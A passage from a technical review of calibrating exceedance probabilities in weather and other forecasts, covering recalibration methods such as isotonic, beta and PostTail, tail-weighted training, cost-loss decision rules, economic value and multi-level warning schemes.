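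Wang and colleagues did this for WeatherNext 2 after EMOS, refitting the curve for each forecast and lead time on the same 60-day window, with all land cells pooled. The forecast-to-observed ratio fell from 1.97 to 0.97. The Brier score fell from 23.8 to 21.0, slightly below STAC's 21.2, though the 95% interval for the difference between the two methods included zero. At this threshold, the one-dimensional curve did about as well as a neural network trained with a special loss, so it is a sensible first thing to try.

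Isotonic regression does have an awkward habit of returning zero. If none of the lowest past forecasts preceded an exceedance, the curve gives every similar forecast a probability of exactly zero. In the table of eight, even a forecast of 10% would become 0. Beta calibration avoids this by fitting a smooth curve with three parameters:

log-odds of the corrected probability = c + a log p − b log(1 − p), with a, b ≥ 0.

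Setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 leaves the forecast unchanged. Changing c to −0.69 halves the odds, so a forecast probability of 10% becomes 5.3%.

Neither method can move a low-ranked case above a high-ranked one. This matters for forecasts eight to ten days ahead. At that range, STAC came much closer than WeatherNext 2 with EMOS to the right number of records, but it ranked the cases less well, as the ROC areas compared earlier show.

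At day 10, miscalibration made up 13.6% of the Brier score for WeatherNext 2 with EMOS and 1.8% for STAC. When Wang and colleagues gave both systems an ideal isotonic correction, fitted to the same cases used for scoring, WeatherNext 2 scored better than STAC (28.0 against 29.5). Remapping can fix the main fault in WeatherNext 2, but improving STAC would require better inputs or a different model.

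Correcting several thresholds separately can also produce contradictions, as can training a separate classifier for each. For example, a forecast might give a 5% chance of passing 35°C and a 4% chance of passing 36°C. If one correction halves the first probability to 2.5% and another leaves the second unchanged, passing 36°C becomes more likely than passing 35°C, which is impossible.

### Adjusting the distribution above a threshold

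A user who also cares how far the outcome will exceed the threshold needs a corrected distribution. The standard method, which Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon proposed in 2018, uses the PIT values of past forecasts. If T(u) is the share of past PIT values at or below u, the corrected CDF is T(F(y)). This flattens the PIT histogram, but the probabilities at a fixed threshold can still have large errors, as in the example of the unfocused forecaster.

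Shahroudi and Kull instead correct the distribution at the threshold itself, with a method called PostTail. It uses two maps. Let P = 1 − F(t) be the forecast exceedance probability and Z the excess PIT. Then

r(p) = P(Y > t | P = p)

s(u) = P(Z ≤ u | Y > t).

The occurrence map r corrects the chance of an exceedance, and the severity map s corrects the shape of the tail above t. With P′ = r(P), the new CDF is

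F′(y) = (1 − P′) × F(y)/F(t) for y ≤ t

F′(y) = 1 − P′ + P′ × s((F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t))) for y > t.

Both lines approach 1 − P′ at the threshold, and both rise with y, so the result is a valid distribution. Above the threshold, the corrected survival function is easier to read:

S′(y) = P′ × [1 − s(1 − S(y)/S(t))].

In the running temperature example, the forecast chance of passing 35°C is 2.3%. If past forecasts of 2.3% preceded exceedances 4.6% of the time, the correction doubles that chance to 4.6%. If also s(u) = u², which means that only a quarter of the exceedances fell in the lower half of the forecast tail, the chance of passing 37°C rises from 0.13% to 0.52%. That is nearly four times as high, because the correction also makes the tail heavier. Below 35°C, the distribution keeps its shape but is scaled down so that the total probability stays at 1, which raises the chance of passing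 33°C from 15.9% to 17.8%.

Shahroudi and Kull estimate r by beta calibration on all past cases. They estimate s by mixing the observed distribution of excess PIT values with the identity, s(u) = u, which on its own would leave the tail unchanged. In their main experiments, the mixture is 90% observed distribution and 10% identity.

The tests of PostTail used eight public datasets, on subjects from concrete strength to the resistance of yacht hulls. The base forecasts came from a small neural network, and the threshold was the 90th percentile of the training outcomes. Tail error was the average distance between the diagonal and the curve that combines occurrence and severity. PostTail reduced this error from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points, while correcting the whole PIT reduced it only to 16.5. Across all the training methods tested, PostTail had the smaller tail error in 80 of 120 paired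 comparisons. The PIT correction usually had better overall calibration, as one would expect.

These averages are noisy because some test sets contain few exceedances. The yacht test sets have only two or three each, and the Boston housing ones have four to six. With five exceedances, even a perfectly calibrated forecast would have an average tail error of about 14 points or more by chance. The larger datasets are more informative. PostTail won all 15 comparisons on a ship engine dataset and 14 of 15 on a protein dataset, but only 6 of 15 on a building energy dataset, which had few exceedances.

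PostTail handles one threshold at a time, so separate corrections at 35°C and 40°C could be inconsistent. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026) avoids this by dividing the whole range of outcomes into intervals. It corrects the shape of the distribution within each interval, then rescales the intervals' probabilities to match the observed frequencies. This produces a single valid distribution. When applied to electricity prices, the method made forecasts of negative prices much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy.

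This coherence comes with a weaker correction of the exceedance probability. With only two intervals, below and above t, the rescaling multiplies the odds of an exceedance by the same constant in every forecast, which is beta calibration with a and b fixed at 1. This can make the expected number of exceedances match the observed number, but it can't fix forecasts that are too high on risky days and too low on safe ones.

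Both methods also apply the same maps in every situation. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) instead lets the correction depend on the inputs to the forecast, and provides a partly parametric form for use when calibration data are limited.

### Changing the training loss

Forecasters who can retrain the model may prefer to fix the tail during training. Giving extreme outcomes more weight, however, brings the forecaster's dilemma into training. If g is the true density and each outcome y has weight w(y), the forecast with density proportional to w(y)g(y) scores best. For example, if exceedances count double and their true probability is 10%, the best-scoring forecast is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%.

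*Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (Wessel, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) tests such weights on EMOS forecasts of British wind speeds. On days with extreme wind, the CRPS was 26% better than with ordinary training. But over all days, the Brier score for extremes was 18% worse, because the model forecast them far too often. The model in *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026) has the same problem after weighted training and needs a separate recalibration step to correct it.

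The threshold-weighted CRPS is safer because it is proper. If the model could represent the true distribution, training with either the weighted or unweighted CRPS would recover it, given enough data. Real models can't, so the choice of score determines where they fit well. For example, a truncated normal has only a location and a scale parameter, and the values that suit strong winds may not suit light ones.

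Wessel and colleagues measured this trade-off at 124 stations, 48 hours ahead. Training on the weighted score above the 90th percentile improved that score by about 1.3% on new data, but made the ordinary CRPS up to 3.6% worse. A mixed loss worked better:

CRPS + γ × threshold-weighted CRPS.

With γ = 20, the truncated normal kept nearly all of the gain in the tail, and its CRPS worsened by only 1.6%. Averaging the CDFs of an ordinary model and a tail-trained one gave a similar compromise and lets the user change the balance without retraining.

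*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* adds a direct penalty for tail miscalibration to the loss. The penalty in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* is

∫₀¹ |O × q(u) − u| du,

where O is the occurrence ratio and q(u) is the u-quantile of the excess PIT values. Both parts matter. If the forecast tail is too light, there are more exceedances than forecast and they go further than forecast, so O and q(u) are both too high and the errors add up. In a perfect forecast the penalty is zero, so it doesn't pull a model away from the truth.

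The study used wind forecasts for the same 124 stations, 72 hours ahead, with a threshold of 12.5 m/s, roughly the 97.5th percentile. It compared EMOS with a neural network that outputs a truncated normal and a generative network that outputs samples. The table shows how errors on new data changed relative to ordinary CRPS training, with γ = 5 for both added terms:

| Model | Term added to the CRPS | Tail calibration error | Overall calibration error | CRPS |
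| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EMOS | tail penalty | −65% | +187% | +4.8% |
| EMOS | weighted CRPS | −45% | +14% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | tail penalty | −2% | +16% | +0.1% |
| Neural network | weighted CRPS | −49% | −10% | +0.1% |
| Generative network | tail penalty | −57% | +42% | +1.0% |
| Generative network | weighted CRPS | −49% | −1% | +0.2% |

The 187% deterioration is large in relative terms because EMOS was well calibrated overall to begin with. In absolute terms, the tail improved by more than the rest deteriorated. The weighted CRPS gave most of the tail improvement with much less deterioration elsewhere, so it looks like the better default. The comparison isn't quite even, because the two terms have different scales, so γ = 5 doesn't give them the same strength.

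The study also trained each network 100 times from different random starting points. The 100 versions had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but some were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others were badly wrong. Adding either term greatly reduced this variation, though it slightly harmed some versions whose tails were already good. Retraining a network can therefore change its tail calibration even when the usual scores stay the same, so it's worth checking the tail again each time.

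More flexible models may lose less accuracy at low thresholds when they are trained to do well at high ones. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* compared linear models with averages of ten neural networks on Dutch wind data. A linear model trained only on thresholds above 12 m/s did well above 15 m/s, but its Brier score at some lower thresholds was about 50% worse than with ordinary training. The networks' forecasts improved slightly above 12 m/s and barely worsened below it.

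But the networks avoided the trade-off partly because their weighting was much milder than the linear model's. Their tuned weight was less than twice as large for storms as for calm air, and the same weighting barely changed the linear model either. Above 17 m/s, the linear model with its own, much stronger weighting still had the best Brier score.

Shahroudi and Kull compared retraining with correcting the forecasts afterwards on their eight datasets. An ordinary model corrected with PostTail had a smaller tail error than a model trained with the tail penalty in 23 of 40 comparisons, which is close to a draw given how few exceedances some of these datasets have. It had a smaller tail error than a model trained with the weighted CRPS in 27 of 40. Training with the weighted CRPS and then applying PostTail gave the lowest average error, 12.9 points.

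### Too few exceedances to learn from

Every method here estimates the tail correction from past exceedances, and a correction based on only a handful can make the probabilities worse. Shahroudi and Kull simulated forecasts that were already calibrated and used about five exceedances to estimate PostTail's correction. Applying the full correction increased the tail error by 26 percentage points.

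A second version of the correction depended on the number of exceedances m. It gave the fitted maps a weight of m/(m + 50) and the identity the remaining weight. The fitted maps therefore get a weight of 9% with five exceedances, 50% with 50 and 80% with 200. This weighting reduced the damage from 26 points to less than one. When the original forecasts had a moderate error, the weighted correction improved them even with five exceedances, while the full correction still made them worse. With about 200 exceedances and a large error, the full correction was best. The constant 50 was chosen for the simulation, so users should test other values on their own data.

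Tail-focused training also needs a lot of data. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues found consistent gains in the weighted score only when they pooled data from enough stations, and they needed more stations for higher thresholds. Training on single stations brought little benefit.

### When conditions change

A correction also relies on future errors resembling past ones. Suppose a forecaster always gives a 10% chance of flooding, and floods occur on 5% of occasions during some dry years. A correction fitted to those years changes the forecast from 10% to 5%. If the climate then turns wet and floods occur on 20% of occasions, the corrected forecast has an expected Brier score 0.0225 above the best possible, compared with 0.01 for the uncorrected one.

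Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, show that this risk is general. Let Π be the true distribution of the PIT values at a given time, U the uniform distribution, and τ the correction map, read as a CDF. The expected improvement in the logarithmic score is

KL(Π ‖ U) − KL(Π ‖ τ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the second distribution is from the first. The first term is the miscalibration before the correction and the second is what remains after it. If the forecast was nearly calibrated, there is little to gain and the correction can easily make it worse. A map fitted once to a long record matches the average miscalibration, so it will be wrong whenever current errors differ from that average.

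Wu and Griffin therefore update the map after each outcome, moving its parameters in the direction that would have most improved the latest forecast. These updates can only respond to errors that have already appeared, so they also use a neural network to predict part of the correction from the shape of the current forecast. In simulations where the miscalibration switched between regimes, the version with the neural network had the best logarithmic score. On nine exchange rates and US inflation, recalibration generally made the PIT values more uniform, but accuracy improved mainly where the original forecasts had been poorly calibrated.

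Updating is much harder for rare events, because a window short enough to follow changing conditions may contain no exceedances. In the heat-record study, the expected number of records in a single grid cell was about 0.2 per 60-day window. The isotonic correction worked with such a short window because it pooled the world's land cells, which together had roughly 1,200 exceedances per window on average. However, many of those came from the same heatwaves, and pooling meant applying the same correction to Siberia and the Sahara. A forecaster with a single river gauge has no such pool, and has to choose between a long record that may be out of date and a recent one with few or no exceedances.

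## When does an exceedance probability improve a decision?

An exceedance probability improves a decision if it leads someone to act differently and the change saves more than it costs. The cost-loss model, which meteorologists have used since the 1950s, is the simplest account of when this happens.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protection costs C, and an exceedance without protection causes a loss L that protection would have prevented. (Damage that happens either way doesn't affect the choice, so L excludes it.) The user's expense is then:

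| | Y stays at or below t | Y exceeds t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect | C | C |
| Don't protect | 0 | L |

If the exceedance probability is p, protecting costs C for certain and doing nothing costs pL on average. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when

p > C/L.

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. With a cost of 5 and a loss of 100 it is 0.05, so the user should protect when the chance of an exceedance is above 5%. In the temperature example, the chance of passing 35°C is 2.3%, so this user should not protect, but a user with a protection cost of 1 and the same loss should.

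The rule is equivalent to checking one quantile. If r is the cost-loss ratio and the distribution is continuous, S(t) is above r exactly when F(t) is below 1 − r, which happens exactly when the (1 − r)-quantile is above t. For the user with a ratio of 5%, the 0.95 quantile is 34.3°C, which is below 35°C, so there is no need to protect. For the user with a ratio of 1%, the 0.99 quantile is 35.7°C, so protection is worthwhile. In a rainfall example from *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021), warning when the chance of more than 100 mm is above 25% is the same as warning when the 0.75 quantile is above 100 mm.

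Many time-series models give no quantile above 0.9. If the 0.9 quantile is above the threshold, the chance of an exceedance is more than 10%, so a user with a ratio of 5% should protect. If it is below the threshold, the user has to assume a shape for the tail above that quantile before deciding.

### Relative economic value

Relative economic value measures how much a forecast saves a particular user. It compares the user's average expense with a forecast to the expense with no forecast and with a perfect one:

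V = (expense without forecast − expense with forecast) / (expense without forecast − expense with perfect forecast).

A value of 1 means that the forecast is as useful as a perfect one, and 0 means that it is no more useful than knowing only the event's frequency, s. A user who knows only s either always protects, at a cost of C, or never does, at an average cost of sL, whichever is cheaper. With a perfect forecast, the user protects only when the event is coming, at an average cost of sC.

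Take the earlier forecaster who gives a 2% chance on half of all days and an 18% chance on the other half, and suppose both probabilities are correct. The event then happens on 10% of days. For users with a loss of 100, the average daily expenses are:

| Cost of protection | Without forecast | With forecast | With perfect forecast | Relative economic value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
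| 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The same forecasts are worth nothing to some users and a lot to others. If protection costs 1, it is worth buying even on the low-risk days, and if it costs 20, it isn't worth buying even on the high-risk days, so in both cases the forecast never changes the decision. The forecasts are most valuable when the cost-loss ratio equals the event frequency, because always protecting and never protecting then have the same average expense.

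A value curve plots V against the cost-loss ratio. Many published curves assume that each user acts at the probability that would have worked best in hindsight. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) points out that such a curve shows the maximum potential value, not the value of acting at a threshold set in advance. The difference can be large. If the forecaster in the table halved both probabilities, to 1% and 9%, a user with a cost of 10 would never protect, and the forecast would be worth nothing. The potential value would still be 0.44, which the user could have obtained by acting at 5% instead of 10%.

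### Value curves for real forecasts

Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, computed value curves for a research ensemble at weather stations around the world. They started from Aardvark Weather, a machine-learning model that makes a single forecast directly from raw observations, and added random variation to produce an ensemble. For temperatures above a station's 90th percentile or below its 10th, the results were:

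| | Ensemble | Single forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak value, 1 day ahead | 0.68–0.71 | 0.47 |
| Peak value, 10 days ahead | 0.26–0.27 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Ratios with positive value for unusual warmth, 1 day ahead | 0.01–0.71 | 0.06–0.56 |
| Ratios with positive value for unusual cold, 1 day ahead | 0.01–0.89 | 0.05–0.71 |

The ensemble helps a wider range of users than a single forecast because each user can choose the probability at which to act, instead of getting the same yes or no as everyone else. But part of the ensemble's advantage probably comes from its extra training, which also made its average forecast more accurate at many stations.

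The value was much lower for strong winds. One day ahead, the peak value was 0.34 for the ensemble and 0.23 for the single forecast, and from day 7 neither had any value. The ensemble is much less accurate than the European centre's operational one, so these figures are not an upper limit on the value of current forecasts.

For rarer events, the potential value curve peaks at a lower cost-loss ratio. In *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026) used archived forecasts from two AI weather models to predict power outages in US counties. In the test year, outages affected 2.3% of the six-hour windows with data, counted separately for each county. The potential value peaked at a cost-loss ratio of 0.022, where it was 0.377 for forecasts one day ahead and 0.302 for forecasts five days ahead.

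Users with very low ratios are hard to help. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that its models provided little or no value for rain and wind when the ratio was below 0.01, probably because these users need to know when it is safe not to protect. With a ratio of 0.001, that means distinguishing a chance of 1 in 500 from a chance of 1 in 5,000, which a small ensemble cannot do.

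### What miscalibration costs

In the heat-record study by Wang and colleagues, one group of cases received record probabilities of 6–10%, averaging 8.0%. Records occurred in only 2.4% of these cases when the probabilities came from WeatherNext 2 corrected by EMOS, and in 6.0% when they came from STAC, the neural-network correction.

Consider a user with a cost of 5 and a loss of 100 who protects in 100 such cases. Protection costs 500 in total. Under the first system it prevents 2.4 losses on average, worth 240, so acting on the forecasts loses 260. Under the second it prevents 6 losses, worth 600, and saves 100. For other costs, treating every forecast in the group as 8%, the results are:

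| Cost of protection | Does the user protect? | Net saving, WeatherNext 2 with EMOS | Net saving, STAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 140 | 500 |
| 5 | yes | −260 | 100 |
| 7 | yes | −460 | −100 |
| 10 | no | 0 | 0 |

Miscalibration leads to a wrong decision only when the user's cost-loss ratio lies between the forecast probability and the true frequency. The user with a cost of 1 should protect under either system, however inflated the forecasts are. The two systems put different cases in this group, so the comparison doesn't show which would save a user more over a year.

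The same reasoning connects the Brier score to money. Suppose the forecast is p, the true chance is a lower value q, and every user has the same loss L. Users with ratios between q and p protect when they shouldn't, and each wastes (r − q)L on average. If users' ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average waste is

∫ from q to p of (r − q)L dr = L(p − q)²/2.

This is the increase in the expected Brier score multiplied by L/2, and it is the same if p is too low. The Brier score therefore treats ratios of 0.9 and 0.02 as equally common among users, which is unlikely for most rare hazards. A user with a known ratio will learn more from the average expense at that ratio.

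A user who knows that a forecast is biased can compensate by acting at a different probability. Taggart and colleagues tested this on two years of daily rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, with warning thresholds of 50 and 100 mm and a cost-loss ratio of 25%. They scored the forecasts by the average expense above that of a perfect forecast. The forecasts that meteorologists had edited by hand tended to overpredict heavy rain, and warning at 34% instead of 25% would have improved their score by 7%. The automated forecasts tended to underpredict, and warning at 16% would have improved their score by 3%. These figures slightly overstate the gains, because the researchers chose the best cut-offs using the same data.

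Moving the cut-off can also make sense when the direction of the forecast's error is unknown. Suppose a forecast of 1.5% could be wrong by up to 3 percentage points, so the true chance is between 0 and 4.5%. For a user with a cost of 2 and a loss of 100, protecting is at most 2 worse than doing nothing in expectation, while doing nothing is at most 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 worse than protecting. A cautious user would therefore protect, even though 1.5% is below the cost-loss ratio of 2%. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) gives formulas for the cut-off that minimises this worst-case regret. If enough past forecasts are available, recalibrating the forecasts is usually better.

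### Threshold calibration

A user may want to estimate the cost of acting on a forecast before relying on it. This estimate can be badly wrong even if the forecast's PIT histogram is flat.

The unfocused forecaster described earlier shows why. This forecaster tosses a coin to choose between a 5% and a 55% chance of an event that happens on 10% of days. A user who can pay 20 to avoid a loss of 100 protects on the 55% days. If the forecasts were right, the user's average expense would be 20 on those days and 5 on the others, or 12.5 overall. The actual averages are 20 and 10, or 15 overall. Never protecting would cost an average of 30 a day if the forecasts were right, but it actually costs 10. The user therefore expects to save 17.5 a day by following the forecasts, but loses 5 a day compared with never protecting.

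Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, call the absolute difference between the predicted and actual average loss the reliability gap. Their remedy is threshold calibration, which requires

P(F(Y) ≤ c | F(t) ≤ a) = c

for every threshold t and all a and c between 0 and 1. The condition F(t) ≤ a selects the cases with an exceedance probability of at least 1 − a, which are the cases in which some user would protect. PIT values must be uniform within that group, and it follows that they are uniform in the remaining cases too. The unfocused forecaster fails because the PIT values on the 55% days are all below 0.5.

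Sahoo and colleagues state that a forecast has no reliability gap for any threshold decision if and only if it is threshold calibrated. Calibration within the groups helps because the average loss depends on how often the user protects unnecessarily and how often the user fails to protect when an exceedance occurs. If the PIT histogram is flat only for all cases combined, which the paper calls average calibration, errors in one group can offset errors in the other.

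The threshold calibration algorithm searches for the values of t and a with the largest error, splits the cases into two groups at that point, and recalibrates each group with isotonic regression. It repeats this until every error is below a chosen limit. Tests of the method used 2,500 simulated users per dataset, each with a different threshold and cost ratio. In one test, a hospital used predictions of how long current patients would stay to decide whether to schedule new ones. Threshold calibration reduced the reliability gap more than the alternatives did, and average calibration sometimes did not reduce it at all.

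But the users' actual losses mostly stayed about the same. A forecast can predict losses correctly without reducing them, and Sahoo and colleagues point out that even a climatological forecast is threshold calibrated. A user with one threshold and one cost-loss ratio needs much less than full threshold calibration. That user can add up the exceedance probabilities on days without protection and compare the total with the number of exceedances on those days. On days with protection, the observed frequency of exceedances should be above the cost-loss ratio.

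### Which forecast is better depends on the user

In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) measured the size of users' costs and how well forecasts predicted them. They compared the European centre's ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model, using 2021 forecasts for Europe. In their frost task, damage grew gradually as the temperature fell over a 3°C range. They varied the critical temperature and the relative cost of the two kinds of mistake.

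The two models had similar CRPS values for temperature. But for forecasts fifteen days ahead, choosing the machine-learning model lowered costs by up to 15% for hardy crops and raised them by up to 11% for sensitive ones. In a task based on heat protection, the better model also depended on the temperature. The differences between the models were small in a task where wind farms chose among 11 actions, perhaps because errors mattered across the whole range of wind speeds.

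These rankings are illustrative. Raeth and Ludwig invented plausible cost functions because they couldn't find real ones, and they checked each model against a different reference dataset, which can affect rankings for extremes. Still, the study gives a good reason to test forecasts on the user's own problem where possible.

### Partial protection and the cost of waiting

Protection often reduces a loss without preventing it. If it removes a fraction η of a total loss L, the rule becomes

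p > C/(ηL).

With a cost of 5 and a total loss of 100, the user should act when the exceedance probability is above 5% if protection is complete, above 10% if it halves the loss, and above 50% if it removes only a tenth of the loss. Sending repair crews to an area before a storm is an example of partial protection, because it doesn't prevent outages but can shorten them. Golkar and colleagues had no measurement of this effect, so they considered reductions of 10–50% in outage length.

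The basic rule also treats the decision as now or never. A power company can wait for a better forecast, but other companies may have hired the available crews by then. Golkar and colleagues measured the share of all outages, weighted by severity, that fell in the 10% of counties with the highest forecast risk. They did this for the most damaging periods of 2024:

| Time before the outage | Share in the chosen counties, all crews available | Share with 60% of crews |
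| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 35.6% | 25.8% |
| 3 days | 31.6% | 24.1% |
| 5 days | 23.8% | 15.8% |

A company that requests crews three days ahead and gets all of them covers more of the outages than one that waits until the day before and gets 60% of them. Waiting is better only if the company can still get at least 83% of its crews, though this threshold is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 63% to 100%. Waiting looked more useful when the researchers counted only outages that had started within the previous 24 hours, which crews have a better chance of shortening.

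More accurate probabilities didn't necessarily improve the choice of counties. Adding information about soil, snow and vegetation improved one-day predictions of outages by 17.5%, but it didn't significantly change the share of outages in the chosen counties.

### False alarms, risk aversion and uncertain thresholds

A user who follows the cost-loss rule may have many false alarms. If the cost-loss ratio is 5%, it is sensible to protect whenever a calibrated forecast gives a 6% probability of exceedance, although protection will be unnecessary 94% of those times. A company that calculates its expected costs can easily accept this, but people who receive public warnings may begin to ignore them.

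One way to allow for this is to add the lost trust to the cost of a false alarm. Suppose protection costs 5, the loss is 100, and each false alarm does further damage worth 3. Warning is then worthwhile when

5 + 3(1 − p) < 100p,

which means that p must be above 7.8% instead of 5%. The damage to trust is hard to estimate, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that it is zero. Taggart and colleagues also suggest requiring a higher probability for early warnings than for those issued at the usual time, so that forecasters have to withdraw fewer of them.

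Fixed limits on false alarms can create bad incentives. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology has annual targets for fire-weather warnings: detect at least 70% of events and keep false alarms to at most 40% of warnings. Taggart and colleagues note that if forecasters have detected plenty of events but issued too many false alarms by late in the year, they could best meet the targets by warning only when an event is nearly certain. The probability required for a warning would then depend on the time of year, which people living in a fire zone would not want.

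Risk aversion usually lowers the probability at which a user should act. The basic rule minimises average expense, which suits a large company that faces many small risks. A farmer who could lose nearly everything has more reason to protect. Suppose the farmer's wellbeing depends on the logarithm of wealth W, a common assumption in economics. With a cost of 5 and a loss of 100, protecting is better when p is above

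log(W/(W − 5)) / log(W/(W − 100)).

This threshold is 1.9% for a farmer with wealth of 110, so a 2.3% chance of damaging heat would justify protection. It rises to 4.8% for a farmer with wealth of 1,000, which is close to the threshold under the basic rule.

Users who are also unsure of the threshold should average the exceedance probabilities over its possible values, not average the thresholds first. Suppose a farmer thinks a crop's failure threshold is equally likely to be 34°C or 36°C. The temperature forecast gives a 6.7% chance of exceeding 34°C and a 0.6% chance of exceeding 36°C, so the chance of failure is their average, 3.7%. Using the average threshold of 35°C would give only 2.3%.

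### Losses that grow with severity

The cost-loss rule assumes that passing the threshold by 0.1°C does as much damage as passing it by 5°C. If the loss is instead k for every degree above t, its expected value is

k × E[max(Y − t, 0)] = k × ∫ₜ^∞ S(z) dz.

The user now needs the area under the survival function above the threshold as well as its height there. The three forecasts in this table have nearly the same chance of passing 35°C:

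| Forecast | Chance of passing 35°C | Average excess if passed (°C) | Expected loss at 1,000 per degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, mean 33°C, standard deviation 1°C | 2.3% | 0.37 | 8.5 |
| Normal, mean 31°C, standard deviation 2°C | 2.3% | 0.75 | 17 |
| Student t with 4 degrees of freedom, mean 31°C, standard deviation 2°C | 2.4% | 1.74 | 41 |

If protection costs 10 and prevents the whole loss, it is worth buying under the last two forecasts but not under the first. No rule based only on the chance of passing 35°C can distinguish these cases. The result also depends heavily on the assumed tail, because the expected loss under the Student t is 2.4 times that under the normal with the same mean and standard deviation.

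Finance has a similar measure called expected shortfall, which is the average outcome beyond a chosen quantile. Unlike value at risk, it reflects how large the losses beyond that quantile are. For a portfolio whose daily loss is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2%, the 99% value at risk is 4.7% and the expected shortfall is 5.3%. If the loss instead follows a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation, they are 5.3% and 7.4%.

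False alarms can also cost more the further the outcome falls below the threshold. Taggart and colleagues show that if both kinds of error cost more in proportion to their size, the user should compare the threshold with an expectile instead of a quantile. The α-expectile is the value x at which

α × E[max(Y − x, 0)] = (1 − α) × E[max(x − Y, 0)].

Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain and, if it rains, the amount is exponential with mean 20 mm. A user with a 10 mm threshold and a fixed cost-loss ratio of 25% should do nothing, because the chance of exceeding 10 mm is only 18%. Equivalently, the 0.75 quantile, 3.6 mm, is below the threshold. If instead the cost of a wrong decision grows with the distance from the threshold, and each millimetre above it costs three times as much as each millimetre below, the user should act, because the 0.75 expectile, 12.4 mm, is above the threshold.

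### Warnings with several levels

Most public services issue warnings at several levels. In the framework by Taggart and colleagues, the user has the same cost-loss ratio for every level, and the service issues the highest level whose exceedance probability is above that ratio. For example, a marine service might issue strong wind, gale and storm warnings at 25, 34 and 48 knots. If the chances of exceeding those speeds are 80%, 40% and 10% and the ratio is 30%, the service should issue a gale warning.

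*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes a more flexible method, in which the required probability can vary with severity. A risk matrix has a column for each severity, a row for each range of probabilities, and a warning level in each cell. The forecaster marks the cell in each column that matches the forecast probability, then issues the highest warning level among the marked cells. An example for Sydney uses 24-hour rain totals above 100, 150 and 200 mm, with probability ranges divided at 10%, 40% and 70%. In it, a forecast with a 66% chance of more than 100 mm leads to an orange warning, the second-highest level.

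The columns need to use exceedance probabilities, not the probability of each band. Suppose forecast A gives a 9% chance to each of the bands 100–150 mm, 150–200 mm and above 200 mm, while forecast B gives 11% to the lowest band and nothing to the others. If the columns used the probability of each band, A would produce no warning, because all its probabilities are below 10%, and B would produce a yellow one. Yet A has a 27% chance of more than 100 mm and a 9% chance of more than 200 mm. With exceedance probabilities, A gets at least a yellow warning.

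Taggart and Wilke find this problem in some published versions of the Met Office's matrix. The matrix also assigns yellow warnings to some severe but unlikely impacts without specifying a minimum probability. Taken literally, this would mean a permanent warning, though Taggart and Wilke acknowledge that Met Office forecasters don't apply it that way. A precise rule makes it possible to score warnings afterwards and ensures that two forecasters with the same probabilities issue the same warning level.

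### A flood service that acts on probabilities

The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) notifies flood authorities when its forecast probabilities reach fixed limits. According to ECMWF's guide to version 5.6, it sends a formal notification when the chance of exceeding the 5-year return level is at least 50% and the flood is forecast to start two to seven days later. ECMWF gives the limit for an informal notification as 40%.

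The 50% rule is also a quantile check, since it requires the median forecast to reach the 5-year level. It would suit a user whose protection costs half the loss it prevents. Many flood precautions, such as checking pumps or moving vehicles, cost much less than half the loss they prevent, so an authority should often take them before a formal notification arrives. The notification is more useful as a signal to examine the forecast closely than as an instruction to act.

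An earlier rule in ECMWF's documentation required only a 30% chance, but three forecasts in a row had to reach it, and at least one single-run forecast had to exceed the 5-year level. Version 5.2 introduced new criteria based on what ECMWF calls the total probability from all the weather models combined. A 30% limit with extra conditions isn't necessarily more sensitive than a 50% limit without them, so the percentages alone don't show whether the service has become more cautious.

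PreventionWeb's *European flood awareness system* summarises an assessment of the service (EFAS) during the floods in northern Germany in December 2023 and January 2024. EFAS sent 17 notifications, 11 of them formal, and the assessment judged its overall performance good. To measure the value of the notifications, we would also need to know what the authorities did because of them and what damage that prevented.

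### Do people decide better when given probabilities?

The calculations so far assume that users understand the probability and act on it correctly. The experimental evidence is encouraging but limited. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc reported in 2012 that including uncertainty in forecasts improved people's weather-related decisions and reduced the harm from forecast errors. Raeth and Ludwig cite this experiment as an example of research on how people, often non-experts, use probabilistic forecasts.

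According to a summary by Taggart and colleagues, a 2015 study by the same two researchers found that false alarms reduced trust in forecasts only moderately, and that adding a well-communicated probability had a stronger positive effect. If this holds outside experiments, a service has some freedom to warn at low probabilities, provided that it also publishes them. Someone who was told that the chance of a flood was 20% has less reason to see a dry day as a mistake than someone who heard only "flood warning".
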